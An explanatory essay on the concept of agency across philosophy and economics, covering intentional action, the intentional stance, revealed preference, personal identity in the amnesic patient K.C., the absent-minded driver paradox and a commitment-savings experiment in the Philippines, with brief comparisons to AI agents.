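# What makes something an agent: humans, firms, states and AI systems compared

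## What philosophers and economists mean by an agent

An agent is something that acts, such as a person posting a letter, a fox raiding a henhouse, a company buying a rival, or perhaps a computer program booking a flight. Philosophers mostly explain acting through intentions and reasons. Economists use the word for whatever makes the choices in a model, and require only that the choices be consistent. The two usages overlap enough to support a working definition of an agent as something whose own goals and information explain its behaviour.

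Writers in both fields have also tied agency to five other properties: links to one's past and future selves, memory, planning, trading, and the capacity to enter binding agreements. Healthy adults have all five, so they are of little help in finding out which ones matter. Unusual cases are more useful, such as a man who cannot recall any event of his own life, a market whose traders bid at random, a committee whose votes contradict each other, a fur company that dates from 1670, a state in default, and a crowd of identical AI models. The word "agent" has many senses, and what we can learn from these cases depends on which one is meant.

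### Acting for a reason

In the loosest sense, an agent is anything that brings about a change, such as acid eating through metal. Philosophers usually use the word more narrowly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* traces the now-standard account to a 1957 book by Elizabeth Anscombe and a 1963 essay by Donald Davidson. On this account, an agent is something that can act intentionally, which roughly means acting for a reason.

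In a 1963 essay reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), Davidson describes a man who flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. The man has done one thing, which can be described in these four ways. He didn't mean to alert anybody, but alerting the prowler is still something he did, because the same event was intentional when described as turning on the light.

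Davidson explained the man's intentional action by what he called a primary reason, which combines a "pro attitude" (a catch-all for wants, duties, tastes and passing whims) with a belief. The man wants the light on and believes that flipping the switch will do it. Davidson also made the controversial claim that this pair of states causes the action, and he counted Anscombe among the writers who rejected it. He argued for the claim with the example of a driver who raises his arm as he nears a turn. The driver knows that he ought to signal and that a raised arm is a signal, so he has a reason to raise it. But he might have raised it to wave at a friend. For the signal to be intentional, he must raise his arm because of the reason, and Davidson could find no good account of that "because" other than cause and effect.

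A want and a belief can cause a movement without making it intentional. Davidson later gave the example of a climber who wants to be rid of the man hanging from his rope and believes that letting go would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that he loses his grip and drops the man, but not intentionally. The encyclopedia entry describes such cases, known as deviant causal chains, as the most serious problem for the theory.

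Other critics find the theory too demanding. Davidson held that only creatures with language have the necessary attitudes, which would exclude the fox. On a milder reading, the theory covers one important kind of agency and leaves room for simpler kinds in simpler creatures. *Active Inference* (2026) applies the standard account to AI as three conditions: an agent's actions must be intentional, rational, and explainable by the mental states that caused them. Anyone who applies these conditions to a machine must first say which of its inner states are beliefs and which are desires, and there is no agreed way to do that.

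### Predicting by belief and desire

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, defined an intentional system as anything that can be predicted well by treating it as rational and attributing beliefs and desires to it. His example was a chess computer. A human opponent could try to predict its moves from its circuits and the laws of physics (the physical stance), or from its program, assuming the program runs properly (the design stance), but neither is practical against a good machine. The opponent can instead assume that the computer wants to win, knows where the pieces are, and will make the most rational move given both (the intentional stance). In 1971 Dennett left open whether such a system really has beliefs. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, went further, arguing that being reliably predictable in this way is all there is to having beliefs.

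An obvious objection is that this makes everything an agent, since even a lectern behaves exactly as if it believed it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to stay there. Dennett answered that ascribing these attitudes to the lectern gives us no prediction we did not already have. A thermostat is a harder case. We can say that it believes the room is too cold and wants it warmer, but the same inner states would concern the water level if someone connected the device to a water tank, so they have little content. As we add eyes, ears, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying its own fuel, fewer interpretations of the device's states fit, until in practice only one does. Dennett placed human beings further along the same continuum, with no sharp break between them and simpler devices.

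Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, wanted a firmer criterion, which he called a "unity condition". An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many cues. The description "seeking food" captures what these episodes have in common, which a purely physiological description is unlikely to do. A simple thermostat has one cue and one response, so an engineer can describe it completely without mentioning goals.

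Dennett also argued that belief is not merely in the eye of the beholder, because although we can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, whether it then works is a matter of fact. He imagined Martians who could predict Wall Street particle by particle, without thinking of anyone as wanting anything. If they tracked only the particles, he argued, they would miss the pattern that a stockbroker ordering 500 shares of General Motors could have moved his fingers in countless other ways with the same effect on the market.

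### How much is up to the observer

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, give the observer a larger role in determining what counts as an agent. They start from four conditions on agency: the system has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to what it senses. They argue that each condition depends on a choice somebody has to make beforehand.

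Abel and colleagues conclude that a system is an agent only relative to a reference frame, their term for a set of choices about the system's boundary, where its actions start, its goals and what counts as adaptation. They illustrate the choice of boundary with an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a stick may or may not count as part of the man feeling his way with it. Whether an action starts inside the system depends on which variables one puts into the causal model. Goals are even harder to pin down. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the goal of doing so, and researchers who try to infer a machine's rewards from its behaviour have long known that a reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, since it makes every action equally good. A rule that always gives the same output for the same input is adaptive if any change of output counts as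 adaptation, but not if only a change of the rule does.

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that this makes agency a property of the perspective rather than an objective feature of the system. They instead classify systems by how they process information internally. Some systems merely react, some keep an internal state but process information by fixed rules, and some change their own rules in response to what has happened to them. Only systems that change their own rules are candidates for agency, which rules out the thermostat.

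The proposal still has trouble with thermostats. Kagan and colleagues list on/off thermostats among the systems that merely react and "bang-bang" thermostats among those with an internal state, but "bang-bang" is the engineering term for on/off. They may have meant a device that keeps track of whether the heating was last on. The classification then depends on which details go into the model, which was Abel and colleagues' point.

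The objection is also weaker than it seems. Speed is relative to a frame too, but a train's speed over the ground is still a matter of fact. Similarly, once an observer has specified the system's boundary and what counts as a goal, evidence can settle the rest. Abel and colleagues go too far when they call these choices arbitrary, because some frames predict far better than others, and they themselves suggest choosing frames by predictive power. Jonas Hallgren's *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance* (2026) describes a slime mould, a single cell with no nervous system, that finds the shortest path through a maze. A control theorist models it as a network of feedback loops, a developmental biologist models it as a goal-directed collective of competent parts, and a cognitive scientist would probably deny that it is an agent at all. In Hallgren's account, each model predicts well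 in some settings and badly in others, which suggests that the choice between them is not arbitrary.

### A consistent ranking

Economists have their own way of inferring goals from behaviour. In *The Economic Agent*, Don Ross traces its development from the Victorian economist William Stanley Jevons to Paul Samuelson. Jevons's agent was a human consumer who ranked goods by the pleasure they gave. In the 1930s and 1940s, Samuelson removed pleasure from the definition and kept only revealed preference, a ranking that an economist infers from choices without making any claim about what goes on in the mind. On this view, if a shopper takes the pears when she could have had the plums for the same money, she ranks pears at least as high as plums.

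The ranking must be complete and transitive. It is complete if, for any two options, the agent ranks one above the other or ranks them equally. It is transitive if, whenever she ranks *x* at least as high as *y* and *y* at least as high as *z*, she ranks *x* at least as high as *z*. With a finite number of options, these conditions guarantee that there is a utility function, which assigns each option a number so that *u(x)* ≥ *u(y)* exactly when the agent ranks *x* at least as high as *y*. Only the order of the numbers matters, so giving three options the values 3, 2 and 1 describes the same agent as giving them 300, 2 and 1.

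The usual argument for transitivity is that anyone whose preferences lack it can lose money without limit. Suppose Ann prefers coffee to tea, tea to cocoa, and cocoa to coffee, each by enough to pay a penny for the swap. She starts with tea. She pays a dealer a penny to swap it for coffee, another to swap the coffee for cocoa, and a third to swap the cocoa for tea. She has her tea back but is three pence poorer, and if her preferences stay the same, she will make the same trades again. No utility function can represent these preferences, because it would need *u*(coffee) > *u*(tea) > *u*(cocoa) > *u*(coffee), which would make *u*(coffee) greater than itself.

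But Ann loses only if she takes each offer as it comes. If she sees the whole sequence ahead, she can refuse the first swap. Someone with gaps in their ranking can also lose money. Ben cannot rank a painting against a holiday, and adding £50 to the painting does not help him decide. His preferences therefore allow him to swap the painting and £50 for the holiday, and then the holiday for the painting alone, which leaves him £50 poorer. Carlo Zappia observes in *Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg Paradox, and the Debate on Subjective Probabilities* that throughout the twentieth century economists took rationality to mean only consistency.

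Most choices are also gambles. The classic treatment of these is by the statistician Leonard Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, a book that first came out in 1954. It has four ingredients: states of the world (rain, no rain), consequences (getting wet, staying dry), acts, which assign a consequence to every state (leaving the umbrella at home), and an agent's preferences among the acts. Beliefs come out of these preferences along with desires. Offer someone £100 if it rains tomorrow or £100 if it does not; if she takes the bet on rain, she is treating rain as more likely than not. Savage proved that when preferences among acts satisfy his postulates, which include completeness and transitivity, there are probabilities *P* and utilities *u* such that the agent ranks every act *f* by its expected utility:

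value of *f* = the sum, over all states *s*, of *P(s)* × *u(f(s))*

The probabilities are unique. The encyclopedia article *Decision Theory* explains that the utilities are also unique once someone chooses a zero and a unit, as with temperature.

An agent who satisfies Savage's postulates chooses as if she were multiplying probabilities by utilities, but she may not actually be doing so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* points out that the probabilities and utilities derived from her preferences need not match her actual beliefs and desires, although such a match may be the best explanation of her choices. Real people often violate the postulates. Against the common opinion, Glenn Shafer argued in *Savage Revisited* (1986) that these violations also weaken Savage's case for the postulates as rules that people ought to follow.

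Savage's theorem also does not specify who or what the chooser is. A preference relation is a set of ordered pairs of acts, and nothing in it shows whether the pairs came from one person, a married couple, a pension fund or a program. The relation describes preferences at a single time, and the postulates do not determine whether next year's preferences belong to the same chooser.

### Whose preferences?

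In *The Strange History of the Economic Agent*, Duncan Foley (2002) traces how economists' idea of an agent changed. For Adam Smith, David Ricardo and Karl Marx, the agent stood for a class, either workers, capitalists or landowners. Later in the nineteenth century, economists merged the classes into one rational consumer whose only function was to choose. During the Second World War, the mathematician John von Neumann analysed a duel between a pilot, who can veer left or right, and an anti-aircraft gunner, who has to guess which. Each does best by picking left or right at random with equal probability, and the analysis is the same whether a human or a servomechanism is flying the plane. According to Foley, economists today treat an individual, a household, a firm or a nation as the agent, depending on which is convenient for the model, and sometimes split one person into several agents with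 conflicting preferences.

John Davis (2001), in *Agent Identity in Economics*, argues that the way economists define an individual agent has a basic flaw: it is circular. Economists tell agents apart by their own preferences, but to know that a set of preferences is Ann's own, one must already have identified Ann. Davis shows that this causes a problem in Gary Becker's model of the family, where the husband's preferences stand for everybody's. The theory then cannot distinguish a husband who gets his way in the family's name from a family that actually shares his preferences.

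Ross accepts most of the facts but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that an economic agent is a theoretical construct that need not resemble a human being. It is whatever the economist assigns a utility function to, which may be a group of neurons in brain research, a household in development economics, or the population of a country in macroeconomics. A whole person is an awkward fit, because the theory of general equilibrium, in which all markets clear at once, requires agents whose preference rankings never change. If a woman stopped liking coffee at forty, the theory would count her as a different economic agent from then on, even though she is the same person.

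Ross's answer is adequate for predicting prices. It is not much help in deciding whether a firm or an AI system is an agent, because anything with a stable enough ranking qualifies by definition, and Davis's question about whose ranking it is remains unanswered. Ross himself returns to people when he discusses welfare, arguing that what most people care about is how particular people fare.

### Hired agents, legal agents and software agents

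Principal-agent theory, a separate branch of economics, uses "agent" for someone who acts on behalf of another party, the principal. Their interests differ, and the principal cannot see everything that the agent knows or does. For example, a shareholder cannot watch the manager all day, so economists ask what pay or supervision would bring the manager's conduct closer to what the shareholder wants. Davis notes that economists using these models assume the agent's authority originated with a principal who was already an independent agent.

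Lawyers use the term more narrowly, for someone with authority to change the principal's legal position. When a sales clerk sells a coat, the contract is between the shop and the customer. An agent in the economic sense often isn't one in the legal sense. For example, a fruit picker on piece rates is a textbook agent to an economist but has no power to sign anything for the farm.

In computing, an "AI agent" is now usually a program built on a large language model (a system trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next) that can take actions, such as sending messages or running code, in pursuit of a task. In *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025), the computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton list seven capacities that make up agency in degrees: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning, learning and autonomy. A sponge larva and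 a robot vacuum cleaner each have a few of these at a low level. Today's AI agents score higher, but humans still set most of their final goals, as a passenger does by naming a destination to a driverless car. That need not disqualify them as agents, because a soldier's orders also come from someone else and still explain what he does once he has taken them on.

### Five properties, and two kinds of person

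An agent's ties to its past and future selves are whatever makes it persist as the same agent from one day to the next. Many philosophers explain human persistence by psychological continuity, the overlapping chains of memory, intention, belief and character that link a person at different times. A company or a program would either need ties of some other kind or have none.

Memory retains information from earlier events so that it can affect later behaviour. Episodic memory is the narrower ability to recollect particular events one has lived through, as opposed to knowing facts. A woman may know that Paris is in France but not remember learning it. Kagan and colleagues treat memory as a precondition of agency, while Chai and Railton list episodic memory among the additional capacities that only more sophisticated agents have.

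Planning is working out a sequence of actions over time and then carrying it out. Chai and Railton include it in their basic list, and the philosopher Michael Bratman built a theory of agency around it.

Trading is giving up one thing for another on terms the other side accepts, such as swapping a coat for a lamp. A trade can end immediately, with nothing owed afterwards. A binding agreement lasts longer and requires commitment, a step taken now that removes or penalises a later option. It also gives the other party a claim, so neither side can change its mind without consequence. A promise to deliver the lamp in March is a binding agreement if a court will enforce it.

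An agent in these senses need not be a person. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that persons differ from other agents in having desires about their own desires. A smoker, for example, may want a cigarette and also want to stop wanting it. A mouse that heads for the cheese and away from the cat is an agent in Dennett's sense, but it presumably has no desires about its own appetite.

A legal person is anything that the law lets own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name. Most companies are legal persons, but a legal person need not be an agent. A shell company with no staff and no business remains a legal person for as long as it stays on the register, though it has no goals of its own and does nothing. Nor are all agents legal persons, since a mouse has goals and pursues them but cannot own property.

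## A man without episodic memory

Kent Cochrane, whom researchers called K.C., worked at a manufacturing plant until October 1981, when he crashed his motorcycle at age 30. The crash damaged much of his brain, most severely the hippocampus, a structure on each side of the brain that most researchers consider essential to episodic memory. After he died in 2014, Gao, Keith and colleagues found that his right hippocampus was 91% smaller than the average for healthy people of his age, and his left was 83% smaller (*Neuropathology of a remarkable case of memory impairment informs human memory*, 2020).

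K.C. could not recall any event of his life from before or after the crash, but he kept most of the facts he had learned before it. He knew when he was born, that he had visited New Orleans during college and that his brother had died. His IQ was average, and he could still play chess and the piano. He rarely retained new information, and after five years working at a library he could not recall its floor plan.

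K.C. could not imagine his future either. When the psychologist Endel Tulving asked him in a 1985 interview what he would be doing the next day, he paused for 15 seconds and said he didn't know. He described his mind as blank, and compared trying to imagine the next day to looking for a chair in an empty room.

In *Individuals with episodic amnesia are not stuck in time*, Craver, Kwan and colleagues (2014) disputed some writers' conclusion that people like K.C. live in a permanent present. K.C. told them that nobody can change the past, and that people can change the future "by doing different things". He put ten of 15 events from his own life in the right order on a timeline, and he did not know about four of the other five. So he knew that he had a past and a future, but he knew it roughly as his biographer might. If an agent has to be able to relive the past or picture the future, K.C.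 was not an agent.

### Was he still the same person?

John Locke made the classic argument for giving memory such importance in the second edition of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1694). He argued that a person extends only as far back as his consciousness does, so a man who remembers doing something is the same person as whoever did it. If he has forgotten it beyond recovery, he is still the same man, meaning the same living animal, but not the same person. By this test K.C. was not the person who had crashed the motorcycle or, once he had forgotten his breakfast, the person who had eaten it, and many different persons did his week's work at the library.

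Thomas Reid showed in 1785 that Locke's test also contradicts itself. He imagined a boy who is flogged for robbing an orchard, grows up to be an officer who captures an enemy flag, and ends his career as a general. The officer remembers the flogging, and the general remembers capturing the flag but has forgotten the flogging. By Locke's test, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, so the general must be the boy. But the general cannot remember being the boy, so by the same test he is not the boy.

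Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) avoids the contradiction by using chains of psychological connections. Two people at different times are strongly connected if they have at least half as many direct psychological links as hold from one day to the next in an ordinary life. They are psychologically continuous if a chain of strong connections joins them, even if they have no direct links to each other. The general is continuous with the boy because the officer links them.

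Memories are only one kind of link, and K.C. still had many of the others, such as lasting beliefs and character traits. Nobody knows how to count these links, so we can't say whether the ones he had came to half the normal number. The biggest break came at the crash. Craver and colleagues describe him beforehand as a bit of a daredevil who worked as a roadie for rock bands and sometimes drank too much, and afterwards as calm, content and quiet. When researchers asked him to describe himself, he described his later personality, so he had somehow learned what he was now like without remembering anything he had done.

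Parfit also argued, using an imaginary operation, that identity matters less than people suppose. He imagines that he is one of identical triplets. His body is dying, and so are his brothers' brains. Surgeons transplant half of his brain into each brother, and he assumes that either half could support his whole mental life. Two people wake up, and each believes he is Parfit, seems to remember Parfit's life and has Parfit's character.

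They can't both be Parfit, because they are two people, who might move to different countries and never meet. Picking one would be arbitrary. The remaining answer is that neither is Parfit and he has ceased to exist. Yet if only one of the transplants had worked, he would have survived, and it is hard to see how the success of the second could kill him. Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, which can connect one person to two later people (or an AI system to two copies), even though identity cannot. Philosophers who think that a person is a living animal, such as Eric Olson, reject this approach. For them, K.C. was plainly the man who had crashed the motorcycle, whatever he remembered.

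Christine Korsgaard argued instead, in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989), that people treat themselves as unified because they have to act, not because they first discover that they are unified. A woman who wants both to go to the cinema and to go to bed has only one body, so she must choose. Much the same is true over time, because most of what people do takes a while. If she enrols in medical school, she is counting on somebody to sit the exams and treat the patients, and she cannot think of that person as a stranger while choosing the career for herself. On this account, Parfit's operation leaves two agents simply because there are now two bodies to direct.

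Korsgaard's argument shows that people who act must assume a continuing self, but not that one exists. That would be a serious gap in a theory of identity. It matters less for agency, where the question is what explains someone's behaviour, because even a false assumption can explain it. K.C. had one body and had to decide what to do with it, so the argument applies to his choices at any given moment. His longer projects are harder to explain. A student who cannot remember enrolling, for example, needs something else to get her to class, such as a habit, a diary or a relative.

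### Money now or money later

If Korsgaard is right, K.C. should have treated his future as his own whenever he had to choose for it. Psychologists can test this by asking what someone would give up now for a later reward. Most people value a reward less the longer they must wait for it, a tendency known as temporal discounting. If K.C. cared only about the present, he would have taken almost any sum now over a larger one later. With no sense of time, he would have picked the larger sum however long the wait. Craver and colleagues report that K.C. valued rewards less when they were delayed, but would still wait for a larger one if it was large enough. His choices were statistically indistinguishable from those of 18 control participants of similar age.

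Kwan (2015), in *Individuals with amnesia are not stuck in time*, tested K.C. and five other men with amnesia, along with 20 healthy controls. She first checked that the patients had trouble imagining the future. Each man saw five words, one at a time, and had five minutes for each to describe something that might happen to him in the next five years. Kwan counted the specific details he gave. Compared with a separate group of 16 healthy people, K.C. scored below the 1st percentile, and four of the other patients scored at or below the 8th.

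The men then made a series of choices about imaginary money. One of them might choose between $1,000 now and $2,000 in a year. If he took the $1,000, the computer offered him only $500 now on the next round, and if he preferred to wait, it offered $1,500. The adjustment halved each time, so six choices were enough to estimate the immediate sum he valued as much as $2,000 in a year. Kwan did this for seven delays, from a week to ten years, and then repeated the procedure with a reward of $100 instead of $2,000.

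All six patients discounted future rewards at normal rates. Compared with the controls, K.C.'s patience was at the 50th percentile for the $100 reward and the 63rd for the $2,000 reward, and none of the patients fell below the 25th for either. In a separate task, the patients also weighed risk normally. K.C. said afterwards that he had gone by a gut feeling. He could not think of any way to spend the money, and kept saying that he supposed he would put it in the bank.

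This is good evidence that people can care about the future without being able to picture it. K.C. ranked sooner and later sums of money much as other people do, which is all that an economist requires of an agent. His ranking also seems to have lasted. Kwan mentions earlier research in which repeated testing did not systematically change the discount rates of amnesic patients or controls, so a man may state the same preference a month later without remembering that he stated it before.

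This is weaker evidence that the patients made their choices the way other people do. Healthy people vary so much in their patience that amnesia could have a fairly large effect and still leave six men within the normal range. The money was also imaginary, although several studies Kwan cites found that people discount real money at about the same rate.

K.C. was normal even in his mistakes. Gao and colleagues report that he preferred a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but preferred a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. Many people choose this way, and nobody who maximises expected utility would. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the two choices imply:

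*u*($3,000) > 0.8 × *u*($4,000)

0.2 × *u*($4,000) > 0.25 × *u*($3,000)

Multiplying the second line by four gives 0.8 × *u*($4,000) > *u*($3,000), which contradicts the first line. A popular explanation is that people foresee how much they would regret turning down a sure $3,000 and ending up with nothing. Craver, Cova and colleagues point out in *An Allais paradox without mental time travel* that this explanation predicts a different pattern in people who cannot imagine their own futures. Since K.C. showed the usual pattern, either he could anticipate regret without picturing it or the explanation is wrong.

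### When imagining is supposed to help

Healthy people become more patient if they first imagine a specific event that will happen around when the later reward arrives. At least a month after the first test, Kwan tried this with the same patients and controls. Each participant named an event they expected at each of the seven delays, such as a granddaughter's birthday party in a month. The patients found this difficult, so everyone could consult a calendar, and one man's mother supplied some of his events. The participants then imagined each event in as much detail as they could before choosing between the sums of money.

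The table compares each man's ability to imagine the future with the extra patience he showed after the cue. Both columns are percentiles relative to healthy people.

| Patient | Cause of amnesia | Detail in imagined future events | Extra patience after a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| K.C. | Motorcycle crash | Below 1st | 5th |
| D.A. | Encephalitis | 4th–5th | 18th |
| D.G. | Cardiac arrest | Below 1st | 73rd–75th |
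| L.D. | Epilepsy and brain surgery | 18th–19th | 30th–32nd |
| B.L. | Electrocution and cardiac arrest | 7th–8th | 88th–90th |
| S.N. | Stroke | 2nd | 27th–30th |

Kwan, Craver and colleagues, in *Cueing the personal future to reduce discounting in intertemporal choice*, concluded that amnesia does not prevent people from adjusting their choices in this way. That is true of the group as a whole but doubtful for K.C., who responded less than any of the others. His difficulty imagining the future does not seem to explain this alone, because D.G. was about as bad at it, and the cue affected him more than it did most healthy people. Detailed personal cues did not help D.G. picture future events any better when Kwan tested this separately. He may have relied on general knowledge instead, since a man can know that his granddaughter's birthday is coming without being able to picture the party.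 Kwan notes that K.C. and D.A., the two who responded least, had the most widespread damage around the hippocampus.

Palombo, Keane and Verfaellie (2015) got a different result. In *How Do Lesion Studies Elucidate the Role of the Hippocampus*, they report that their amnesic patients also discounted normally without cues, but that cues made no difference. Their cues, however, were specific scenes the researchers had made up, such as spending $54 at a bar in a month's time, whereas Kwan used events from the patients' own calendars. They also asked participants to describe what they were imagining. The patients' descriptions had very little detail, and among the healthy participants, the more vividly people described a scene, the more the cues reduced their discounting. Kwan did not ask for descriptions, so her explanation for D.G. remains a guess.

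Both studies found that people with severe amnesia traded off present and future normally when nobody asked them to imagine anything, and for the question of agency this shared finding matters more than the disagreement. Some of them lacked a way to make themselves more patient. That is a real loss, especially if, as Harry Frankfurt thought, persons are special because they care about which desires they have, but someone who cannot change his preferences still has preferences.

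All these tasks also showed the patients everything they needed to know on a screen. Memory matters more when people have to gather the information themselves. In the Iowa Gambling Task, players draw cards from four decks, two of which pay large prizes but lose money in the long run. K.C. did poorly at it, according to Gao and colleagues, perhaps because he forgot which decks had cost him money. Recklessness is an unlikely explanation, because he was neither impulsive nor prone to risk in a gambling test that did not rely on memory. Rats with damage to the hippocampus do become impatient, and Palombo and colleagues suggest that memory is the reason here too, because a rat has to learn about each delay by sitting through it.

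### The absent-minded driver

Economists have studied a simpler kind of forgetting, in which somebody reasons perfectly but loses one piece of information. *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a man in a bar planning his drive home. The motorway has two exits that look exactly alike, and when he reaches one he will not remember whether he has already passed the other. The first exit leads to a bad part of town, which is worth 0 to him. The second leads home, which is worth 4. If he passes both, he has to spend the night in a motel, which is worth 1.

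He would like to drive past the first exit and take the second, but he can't follow that plan because he will not know which is which. He has to do the same thing at both. If he always leaves he gets 0, and if he always drives on he gets 1. He can do better by leaving it to chance. Suppose that at each exit he drives on with probability *p*. He then takes the first exit with probability 1 − *p*, takes the second with probability *p*(1 − *p*), and reaches the motel with probability *p*². His expected payoff is

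0 × (1 − *p*) + 4 × *p*(1 − *p*) + 1 × *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*²

The slope of this curve, 4 − 6*p*, is zero at *p* = 2/3. So his best plan is to drive on two times out of three, for an expected payoff of 4 × 2/3 − 3 × 4/9 = 4/3.

The trouble starts when he reaches an exit. On this plan, 30 trips would take him to the first exit 30 times and to the second 20 times. When he finds himself at an exit, then, the probability that it is the first is 30/50, or 3/5. Suppose he now considers driving on with some new probability *q*, both here and at any exit still to come. If this is the first exit, he can expect 4*q* − 3*q*². If it is the second, he can expect 4(1 − *q*) + *q*, which is 4 − 3*q*. Weighting these by 3/5 and 2/5 gives

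3/5 × (4*q* − 3*q*²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3*q*) = 8/5 + 6/5 *q* − 9/5 *q*²

This is highest at *q* = 1/3, where it equals 9/5, whereas sticking to the plan gives only 8/5. He seems to have a good reason to abandon the plan, even though his tastes haven't changed and he has learned nothing new, since he knew all along that he would come to an exit.

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is any paradox. They argue that the driver at an exit can decide only what to do there, and has to take what he does at the other exit as given. Suppose he drives on with probability 2/3 at the other exit. Leaving now is worth 4 if this is the second exit, which has probability 2/5, and nothing otherwise, so its expected value is 2/5 × 4 = 8/5. Driving on is worth 1 if this is the second exit. If this is the first, driving on takes him to the second, where he goes home with probability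 1/3 and to the motel with probability 2/3, which is worth 4/3 + 2/3 = 2. The expected value of driving on is therefore 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1, which is also 8/5. Since neither option is better, he has no reason to depart from the plan.

The reply also shows what was odd about the tempting calculation. It assumed that the driver would use his new probability at an exit ahead of him but had used the old one at any exit behind him. If the argument for changing the plan is good at this exit, it was just as good at the last one, and he would have changed his mind there too.

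Piccione and Rubinstein were not satisfied with the reply by Aumann and colleagues. They asked why a driver should believe that changing his mind now tells him nothing about what he will do at the next exit, where his circumstances will be identical. They also thought the puzzle was strongest when the driver cannot randomise. His best plan is then always to drive on, for a payoff of 1. But on that plan he is equally likely to be at either exit, so leaving now is worth 1/2 × 4 = 2. Leaving still looks better than driving on even if he holds his choice at the other exit fixed. If he plans always to leave instead, he knows that any exit he reaches is the first, and driving on this once would get him home. Whichever plan he chooses, he has a reason to abandon it when he reaches an exit. The reply therefore works only for a driver who can toss a suitably weighted coin.

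Even with the coin, the value the driver expects from his trip rises from 4/3 in the bar to 8/5 at an exit. Trips that get past the first exit are worth more on average, and they count double when he asks where he is because they bring him to two exits instead of one. *Remarks on the absentminded driver* (2003) argues that this change, which the driver can foresee, gives him no real reason to abandon his plan.

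Whether the driver is one agent or two is part of the dispute. The economist Itzhak Gilboa modelled him as two agents, one for each exit, who are equally likely to come first and who each take the other's behaviour as given. If both follow the same rule, they drive on with probability 2/3, just like the single driver. But two agents could also follow different rules. If one always leaves and the other always drives on, they get 4 when the one who drives on comes first and 0 when he comes second, for an average of 2. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that the absent-minded driver can't achieve this. He has the same goal and the same information at both exits, so he can't follow a different rule at each.

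That is a good reason for calling him one agent. He cannot remember the previous exit or control what he does at the next one, but a single set of preferences and a single line of reasoning explain what he does at both. He might even manage without remembering his plan. If he can choose at random, driving on with probability 2/3 is the only rule that passes Aumann, Hart and Perry's test, so he could work it out again at each exit. But if he had arranged to meet a friend at one of two equally good cafés, he could not work out which one by reasoning. He would have to rely on a note in the glovebox, much as some AI systems rely on files they wrote earlier.

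## Savers who locked their own accounts

The absent-minded driver has trouble following his plan because he can't tell which exit he has reached. More often, people remember a plan but abandon it because, when the time comes, they would rather do something else. In 2003 a small rural bank in the Philippines offered some of its customers an account designed to protect against this. They couldn't withdraw their money until they reached a date or a sum they had chosen. The account paid the same interest as an ordinary one, so they earned no extra interest for giving up access. More than a quarter of the customers offered the account accepted.

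Locking an account would make little sense for someone who expected to keep wanting the same things, because she could leave the money alone. To explain the savers' choice, economists had to drop the assumption that people's preferences stay the same over time.

### Why people depart from their own plans

In 1955 the economist Robert Strotz analysed why someone might make the best plan she can and later prefer to depart from it, although she has learned nothing new. Economists call this time inconsistency. Strotz traced it to the way people discount the future. A person's ranking of future payoffs can change as time passes unless she cuts their value by the same proportion for each day of delay. In that case, all the values rise by the same proportion as the payoffs get closer, so their order stays the same.

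The usual modern formula has two discount factors, which *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) calls the present-bias factor, β, and the standard discount factor, δ. If *u*₀ is today's payoff, *u*₁ is tomorrow's and so on, then

value today = *u*₀ + β × (δ*u*₁ + δ²*u*₂ + δ³*u*₃ + …)

The factor δ slightly reduces the value of an outcome for each day it is delayed. The factor β applies a single further reduction to any outcome that is not immediate, however long the delay. The formula describes Strotz's consistent planner when β is 1 and a present-biased person when β is less than 1.

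Suppose Clara halves the value of all later payoffs (β = ½) and does not otherwise discount them (δ = 1). Tomorrow she could fill in a tedious tax form, at a cost of 6, and the day after she would get a refund worth 10. The plan is worth

today: ½ × (−6) + ½ × 10 = +2

tomorrow: −6 + ½ × 10 = −1

So today she wants to fill in the form tomorrow, but she won't want to when the time comes. If she instead took 10% off the plan's value for each day of delay, it would be worth 2.7 today and 3 tomorrow, and she would carry it out.

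Clara's response depends on how well she knows herself. If she is naive, she expects to be as reasonable tomorrow as she feels today, so she plans to fill in the form but doesn't. If she foresees the lapse but can't prevent it, she plans around it, perhaps by not spending the refund in advance. If she can also commit, she might give a friend some money to keep unless she finishes the form. Any amount worth more than 1 to her is enough, since tomorrow she would rather lose 1 by filling in the form than lose more by skipping it. She then fills in the form and gets her money back. The arrangement is worth 2 to her today.

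### The experiment in Mindanao

The Philippine account was a commitment of this kind. *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, 2006) describes how the researchers designed it with the Green Bank of Caraga, on the island of Mindanao, and tested it on 1,777 existing or former customers. They offered the account to 842 of these customers, chosen at random. Marketers visited another 466 and urged them to set a goal and save more, but did not mention the account. The remaining 469 got no visit.

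Marketers made the offer to 710 people, and 202 of them (28%) opened an account. Most chose a date when they could withdraw their money, while 62 chose a sum they had to reach first. Nearly half were saving for a celebration such as Christmas or a local fiesta. Customers did not have to add any money after the opening deposit of 100 pesos (about $2), but the bank would release their savings early only for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area. For a small fee, 167 customers also took home a locked money box. Only the bank had the key, though the box was easy to break.

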